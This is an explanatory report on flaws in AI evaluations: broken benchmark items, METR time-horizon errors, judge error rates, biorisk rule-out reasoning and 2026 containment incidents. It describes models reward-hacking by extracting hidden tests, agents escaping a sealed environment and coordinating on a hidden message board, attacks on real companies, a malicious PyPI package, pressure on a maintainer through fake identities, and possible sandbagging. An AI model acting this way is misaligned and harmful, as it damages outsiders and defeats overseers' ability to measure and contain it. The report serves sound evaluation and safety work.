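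The Stanford researchers wanted to find bad questions without reading thousands of them. They started from the usual practice of summing up a model by its total score. If the total captures all the information the test gives about a model's ability, the chance that model i answers question j correctly must have the form σ(θᵢ − zⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. Greater ability then raises the chance of success on every question, so models that do well on one question should tend to do well on any other, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass breaks this pattern and is worth checking.

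Truong and colleagues applied this method to nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the worst benchmark, 84% of those 50 had real flaws. The figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the method had selected the questions most likely to be flawed. Many of the flaws were in the scoring. One GSM8K question gave prices in the form "$0.25", and the scorer accepted "$7" as the total but rejected "$7.00".

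The method has limits that matter for safety testing. The researchers recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, but a company with a private test of cyberattack skills may have results only for its own models. Questions that require different skills can also correlate negatively without being faulty. For example, a model that knows a lot about chemistry and has been strictly trained to refuse might answer general questions well and decline the dangerous ones.

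### What carries over to safety tests

Capability benchmarks already influence safety decisions. OpenAI uses coding results when it applies its Preparedness Framework, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted SWE-Bench Pro partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The broken tasks therefore directly affected some safety evidence.

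The same kinds of error should occur in tests of hacking or biological knowledge, which also depend on working environments, correct answers and fair scoring, but the percentages shouldn't be the same. A company's cyber test may be better or worse built than SWE-Bench Pro, and the 30% figure doesn't show which. A broken scenario also has a larger effect in a smaller test, lowering the maximum score by almost 7 percentage points if there are 15 scenarios and by about 0.14 if there are 731.

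One of the nine benchmarks in the Stanford study, AIR-Bench, is a safety test. It contains 5,693 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, most of them requests that a model should handle carefully or refuse. One of its original authors reviewed the suspicious questions. One prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. The prompt is meant to test whether a model will write a demeaning stereotype. Models got better safety scores when they misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds.

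This error hides a danger, since a model that understood the slang might well have written the stereotype. The review also found inconsistent grading. Generic business advice passed if it briefly suggested consulting a professional, while responses to truncated medical prompts had to meet very demanding criteria. Truong and colleagues show that these flaws exist but don't calculate how much they changed any model's overall safety score.

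Some faults in a test environment do harm directly, as when misconfigured networks let models reach real systems in 2026.

### METR's time horizon and the correction of March 2026

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely quoted measures of progress in AI, and METR has published several corrections and doubts about it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it much as AISI defines its horizon for cyber tasks, except that METR usually quotes the task length for a 50% chance of success instead of 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. This does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a common misreading that one of the measure's creators corrects in a note from METR (2026). The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

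To calculate the horizon, METR runs a model several times on each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the time a human takes on the task and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is 50%. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 but 45 minutes when β is 0.5.

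Until March 3, 2026, the fitting program also mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data determine the high part of its curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Every run and score was correct, and the error was entirely in the calculation. Overstating what recent models could do is less dangerous than understating it, but the error also made progress look faster than it was.

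A 20% error is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting equally reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. In one check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed by Claude Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without a few odd failures on easy tasks.

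The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### When a model cheats

Cheating changed METR's estimates much more than the faulty calculation had. According to OpenAI, METR's results for GPT-5.4 at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

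GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating runs.

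| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, although it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

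METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it, and readers who saw only "11.3 hours" would think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

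The standard method is better for measuring how much honest work a model can do than for measuring how dangerous it is. Extracting secret tests from a computer is a hacking skill, and an attacker doesn't care whether a break-in followed the intended route. A cheating run may therefore be a failure in a software test and also evidence of cyber capability and a tendency to break rules, which testers lose if they record only "fail".

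The amount of cheating also depends on the test. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect it, so another evaluator using different instructions might have seen less. Training can also encourage cheating if it rewards shortcuts.

### Errors by judges

Two rates describe how accurately a person or model judges whether runs contain violations. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged.

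Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity reviews 10,000 runs from a model that commits a violation in 1% of them. The judge flags 80 of the 100 violations and also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 clean runs, or 99. It classifies nearly 99% of all runs correctly, but 99 of its 179 flags (55%) are false, because clean runs outnumber violations by 99 to 1.

The measured violation rate is 1.79% instead of 1%. If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate of 1% and dividing by 0.79 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which gives 1%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the judge's real specificity were 98.5% and the testers still assumed 99%, they would measure 2.29% and correct it to 1.6%.

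Uncorrected results can also hide improvement. Suppose a new model commits violations in only 0.1% of runs, down from 1%. In 10,000 runs, the same judge flags 8 of the 10 violations and about 100 clean runs, so the measured rate falls only from 1.79% to 1.08%. Uncorrected results can also show a false improvement when a newer model conceals its violations better. If the judge's sensitivity drops to 40% while the true violation rate stays at 1%, the measured rate falls from 1.79% to 1.39%, a drop of more than a fifth.

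A judge that does well in one setting may do badly in another where violations are rarer. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were invalid, and 98% of the questions it flagged were invalid. If o1 caught 80% of the invalid questions, the same error rates would make only about 54% of its flags correct when violations occur in 1% of runs. Developers who validate a judge on a sample full of obvious violations will overestimate how reliable its flags are in ordinary runs.

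### Finding the errors

Reading transcripts catches the widest range of faults, because a transcript can show why a run failed or succeeded. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR's whole process, including restarts when the software breaks, usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is a long time just before a launch.

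The choice of transcripts to review affects the result, because checking only suspicious successes can only lower the score and checking only failures can only raise it. Testers should therefore review both, along with a random sample of unsuspected runs. For the judge described above, 20 of the 9,821 unflagged runs are violations. Someone who read 500 unflagged runs at random would have about a 36% chance of finding no violations, so a clean sample of that size is only modest reassurance.

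Before an evaluation, developers can check that every task has a solution, usually by submitting a known solution in the same environment the model will use and seeing whether it passes. This would catch a missing file or a dead server, but it can miss tests that are too strict. Each SWE-bench task came with a working human fix, and the over-strict tests accepted that fix while rejecting other correct ones. A second solution, written by someone who has seen only the instructions, is a better check. Developers can also submit an incomplete solution, which should fail, to see whether the test is too lax.

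Reruns reveal faults that occur by chance, such as a server that sometimes fails to start. They don't help with a fault that is the same every time, because a model will fail an impossible task in 64 runs out of 64. When a model has cheated, the most informative rerun is one with the loophole closed. If the model then solves the task honestly, the testers no longer have to guess how to count the original run.

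Evaluators need to validate judges against human decisions on runs from the actual test, including some that the judge didn't flag. Human reviewers make mistakes too. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged, even though five engineers had studied each task. Having several reviewers decide independently, and reporting how often they disagree, gives readers some idea of how far to trust the labels.

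Keeping tasks private prevents leaks but reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. SWE-bench's tasks were open, so models could memorise the answers, but anyone could examine the tests. FrontierMath kept all but twelve of its problems private, so outsiders had to wait for Epoch's own audit to learn about mistakes. Developers have good reason to keep dangerous-capability tests secret, since the tasks may contain information useful to attackers. They could still publish how many tasks they excluded as broken, how many runs they rescored and why, and how often their judges were wrong, without revealing the tasks.

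## Evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models attacked real companies and tried to deceive real programmers. These were containment failures, in which a model under test acts on systems or people that its testers did not intend it to reach. Such failures put outsiders at risk, while most faults in a test only distort its score.

An evaluation can reach real systems in three ways, all of which happened in 2026. Testers may leave an environment open by mistake, a model may break out of a sealed environment, or a model may misuse internet access that testers deliberately provided. In each case the testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full capabilities.

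### An environment left open by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in test environments supplied by Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve a secret string. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

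In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

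The earliest of these incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed any of them at the time. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and began looking for incidents of its own. It found the three the next day, notified those affected on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the attacks. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so the evidence had been available for months.

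The July review covered 141,006 runs. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for runs with possible internet access, and the agent missed some of them. Staff found the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, about eight months later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

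Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but the staff already knew about the four when they designed the scan, so finding them again is only weak evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of incident.

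At least one Irregular customer besides Anthropic was affected. According to a commentary in SC Media, OpenAI disclosed a case in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain and the model attacked the real site. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* also lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models involved in similar incidents.

SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one issue in one evaluation scenario, but Anthropic counts three different scenarios in its first three incidents. The companies may be using "scenario" differently, but other customers would need to know which description is right to work out whether their own tests were affected.

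### A sealed environment that agents broke out of

OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access. Agents could obtain software only through an internal package service, but they found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to get out. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

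The agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, so the attack was also an attempt at reward hacking.

OpenAI had several warnings. Its technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in the package service and gaining forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
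- On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions.
- On July 7, cyber evaluations resumed, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

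Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. After a new internal alert on July 19, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public on July 21, one day after linking its agents to the intrusion but eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents gain forbidden internet access.

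In its investigation, OpenAI could examine the agents' actions and reasoning, and SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions. But OpenAI's routine monitoring of chains of thought had focused on internal coding work rather than research tests. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated under access terms agreed with OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

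### A test with internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI isolated the agents from its own systems but gave them internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions a real attacker would have. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The usual margins of error assume independent runs, so they would make the 21% look more precise than it is.

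In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4.

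Willison found the attacks unsurprising because AISI had left the network open and the filters off. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. The setup made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 made so many more of them than the other models.

| Case | Activity | Who first noticed | Public disclosure |
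|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, in old transcripts, July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in old transcripts, August | September 9 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| AISI | July 25–28 | AISI's security team, July 28 | August 4 |

There have probably been more incidents than the known ones. Anthropic found its cases only because another company's disclosure prompted a search, and a developer that has not searched its old runs cannot rule out similar incidents. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and reported on August 31 that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

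### What a false instruction does to the evidence

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, which was untrue. A model's attack on a real company may be an honest mistake if the model believes such a statement, but shows a willingness to harm outsiders if it doesn't. The transcript can look much the same in both cases.

Suppose a careful model would attack a system it knew to be real in 5% of runs, and a reckless model would do so in 80%. If the testers describe the environment accurately, the reckless model is 16 times as likely to attack. But if both models believe everything they can reach is simulated, both might attack in 90% of runs, and the testers couldn't tell from an attack which model they had.

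Testers can't determine what a model believed just by reading what it wrote. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on those statements.

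The revised account draws on resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence it sees, to observe what it does. In the PyPI case, giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing.

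The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model had stopped on its own, which Anthropic presented in July as a cautiously hopeful sign. But it continued the attack in most of the resampled runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

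The AISI incident suggests that the false statement is only part of the explanation, since AISI had intentionally given its agents internet access. Anthropic replayed this incident too, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had first edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped voluntarily in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports that three other models started the attack in 0–13% of replays from the same point.

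These results make an innocent misunderstanding less plausible for Mythos 5, but they don't rule it out. AISI's exercise also took place on a simulated network, and the model sometimes argued that the project's maintainers were part of it. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Weaknesses in testing practice

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Relying on one layer is especially risky when a company runs a very large number of tests. If one run in 20,000 would reach a real system, a developer that makes 140,000 runs has about a 99.9% chance of at least one incident. A monitor that stopped 90% of these attempts would reduce that chance to about 50%, and a second, independent monitor that stopped 90% of the rest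 would reduce it to about 7%.

Layers that share a weakness give much less protection than this calculation suggests. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the run. They would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that also check network traffic depend less on the model's account of its actions.

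Review after the fact was another weak point. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a random 5% sample would have had about a 70% chance of including none of them. Even a complete review afterwards can't stop an attack, although it can help the victims find out sooner.

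Testers also need to know which past runs used a faulty setup. SC Media's commentator recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the harness or environment, the network access, the permitted targets, and the model and its safeguards. If someone later finds a fault, the evaluator could look up the affected runs and notify every customer whose tests used the same setup. Without such records, the evaluator has to reconstruct the list from whatever logs remain. Anthropic's overlooked set of transcripts shows how an incomplete list can hide an incident even from a developer looking for one.

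Impossible or faulty tasks can make a test less accurate, and they also contributed to the failures. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to believe that they could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

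Large reasoning budgets and disabled filters help testers avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but they also give the model more opportunity to do harm during the test. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Testers should therefore strengthen containment before they try harder to elicit a model's capabilities.

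### Changes since the incidents

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and resumed them with new controls. A classifier now watches internal tests in real time, and if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

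- keep test environments offline by default and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
- confirm that each task has a solution;
- state which targets and actions are permitted;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, and a false description of the environment can't plausibly excuse a model that breaks it. Evaluators still need a closed network, since a model may ignore the instruction.

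OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in an isolated virtual machine, with separate network controls around it. It is also extending chain-of-thought monitoring to research tests. According to OpenAI, the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. An alert might not have been enough, because staff had received one on June 27 and let the run continue. A new response rule may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

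AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring. It is also checking that tasks can be solved as intended and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Outsiders have begun to check some of these accounts. Anthropic released the PyPI transcript and signed an agreement giving METR access to staff and further transcripts for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its incident.

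## When capability results can rule a danger out

If a test has no broken tasks, the harness was good and nobody cheated, the developer has an accurate score. But its safety framework describes dangers rather than scores, so the developer has to infer "the model is below the threshold" from "the model solved 35% of our tasks." Readers can't judge that conclusion without seeing the inference behind it.

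A developer can rule a danger in by concluding that the model has the capability, or rule it out by concluding that the model lacks it. If the evidence fits both conclusions, the developer can say only that it cannot rule the danger out. A cautious developer then adds protection anyway, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In their Epoch AI study *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) quote Anthropic explaining that it could not clearly rule out the risk of the model helping people with basic technical training obtain weapons.

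### What a rule-out assumes

A low score rules out a danger only if four premises hold:

- The tasks stand for the threat, so that a model able to cause the harm would do well on them.
- Elicitation was strong enough to bring out what a capable user could get from the model.
- The developer chose the cut-off before seeing the results and can give a reason for it.
- The model did not hold back, either by refusing or by deliberately underperforming.

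Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose the staff think a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If all four premises hold, a dangerous model would score below the cut-off 2% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. A low score then reduces the chance of danger from 30% to about 1%.

Now suppose each of the four premises independently has a 90% chance of holding, so the chance that all four hold is about 66%. If any of them fails, a dangerous model is as likely to score low as a harmless one. The same low score now reduces the chance of danger only to about 13%. In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous model did 50 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, so release was the better choice only if the chance of danger was below about 2%. The staff would therefore be right to release the model in the first case, but releasing it in the second would be a serious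 mistake.

### Why ruling a danger in takes less

A genuine success is evidence of a capability even if the harness was poor and the model refused half the tasks, so two of the four premises are unnecessary. The developer still has to show that the success was genuine and that the task was close enough to the threat.

How much a capability result reveals about a danger depends on whether the tested task is necessary or sufficient for the harm. Knowing how to rescue a failing virology experiment is roughly necessary for helping an amateur make a virus, but it isn't sufficient, because the amateur also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Failing a necessary task therefore helps to rule the danger out, while passing it removes one obstacle without proving the danger. Ho and Berg likewise say that a poor result on a biology test is a good sign but a strong one is highly ambiguous.

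Cybersecurity tests can come much closer to the actual harm, because a model can attack real software on an isolated machine. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the results that accompanied OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. Using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In tests by Irregular, it also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system.

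No model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target. Those failures would matter a great deal to a developer trying to rule the danger out. They matter less here because the rating depends on what the model did achieve. Whether that was enough depends on how well defended a target has to be under OpenAI's definition of Critical.

In August, OpenAI conceded only that it lacked the evidence to call GPT-6 Astra safe, which is the weakest of the three verdicts. In September it ruled the danger in, a claim that evidence could refute.

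### Question sets and saturation

Developers can't let someone build a biological weapon to test how much a model helps, so they use substitutes. The cheapest are question sets that a program can mark. By Ho and Berg's count, these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Some question sets are more informative than others. Ho and Berg compare the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, to a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, the model must find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg think more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology experiments, often with images. Its questions depend on experience that people rarely write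 down, and expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own specialities.

Models now score far above that. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for OpenAI's model, excluding questions the model refused. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable. Every recent frontier model passes that mark, so passing no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. The test can therefore no longer rule out danger, even though models still get about 40% of the questions wrong.

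Comparing new models with old ones doesn't help much either, because the differences have become so small. When Anthropic recently updated its VCT software, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT, but lower on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

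Refusals can distort these scores by much more than three points. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved laboratories that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of risky biological knowledge. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would think Rosalind knew much more biology.

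OpenAI deals with this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On that score, Rosalind reaches 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability. The method is crude and can overstate capability, since a model may refuse a question it couldn't have answered, but it prevents a model from getting below the cut-off by refusing. Anthropic instead runs the tests most affected by refusals on an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused.

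Neither method deals with a model that answers badly on purpose (sandbagging). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2's results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly and worries about sandbagging. There is no direct evidence of it here, and small falls are common, but a lower score on a dangerous capability is no longer straightforwardly good news.

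### Experts as a standard of comparison

When question sets stop being informative, developers ask specialists to work with the model on a catastrophic scenario and rate how much it helped. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means the kind of rare insights only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

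No rater gave the model a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that it can't replace the rarest experts, but only weakly, because there were so few raters. If one specialist in five would have found the model world-class in their own field, a panel of three would include no such specialist about half the time, and a panel of ten would include none about 11% of the time. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, accepts that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that the verdict depends heavily on the subjective views of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

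Anthropic also ran an exercise with a harmless purpose, in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialist and generalist plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

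Anthropic agrees with its partner in the exercise that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is the most awkward result for a developer claiming that its model can't substitute for scarce specialists. Anthropic can reply that a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not one of a handful of world leaders, and that specialists still noticed technical trade-offs the model had missed. Five teams are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, the result shows that whether a model meets a threshold depends heavily on which experts the threshold refers to.

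### An uplift trial in the laboratory

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than without it. An uplift trial measures this directly by giving the model to some participants and not others. Most earlier published trials tested planning on paper, which leaves out the manual skill that sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons regard as the main barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested participants in a laboratory instead.

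The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus widely used to deliver genes. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

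Only four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. With successes this rare, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time. The absence of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence about whether the models helped.

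Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the study, including a basic pipetting exercise and a measurement task. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, 28 would succeed with a model under the central estimate, with an interval from 15 to 52. The result is compatible with models that slightly hinder novices and with models that more than double their success rate, but it makes a tenfold improvement for the average novice unlikely.

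The danger may come from unusually able and determined people rather than the average novice, though. A catastrophe would need only one group of them, and a trial of students paid by the hour for eight weeks reveals little about such a group. However, the participants' work was probably easier than an attacker's would be, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials in secret.

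The intermediate results somewhat favour the models. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and, according to Homeland Security News Wire, found that incorrect advice was frequent and that a lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier.

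That finding makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. If the only obstacle had been a lack of practical skill, which is hard to convey in text, the results might have remained relevant for years, but developers are steadily correcting wrong advice. The participants mostly used models available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models gave most novices modest help, but can't use it to rule out a danger from a model released in late 2026.

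### The missing argument

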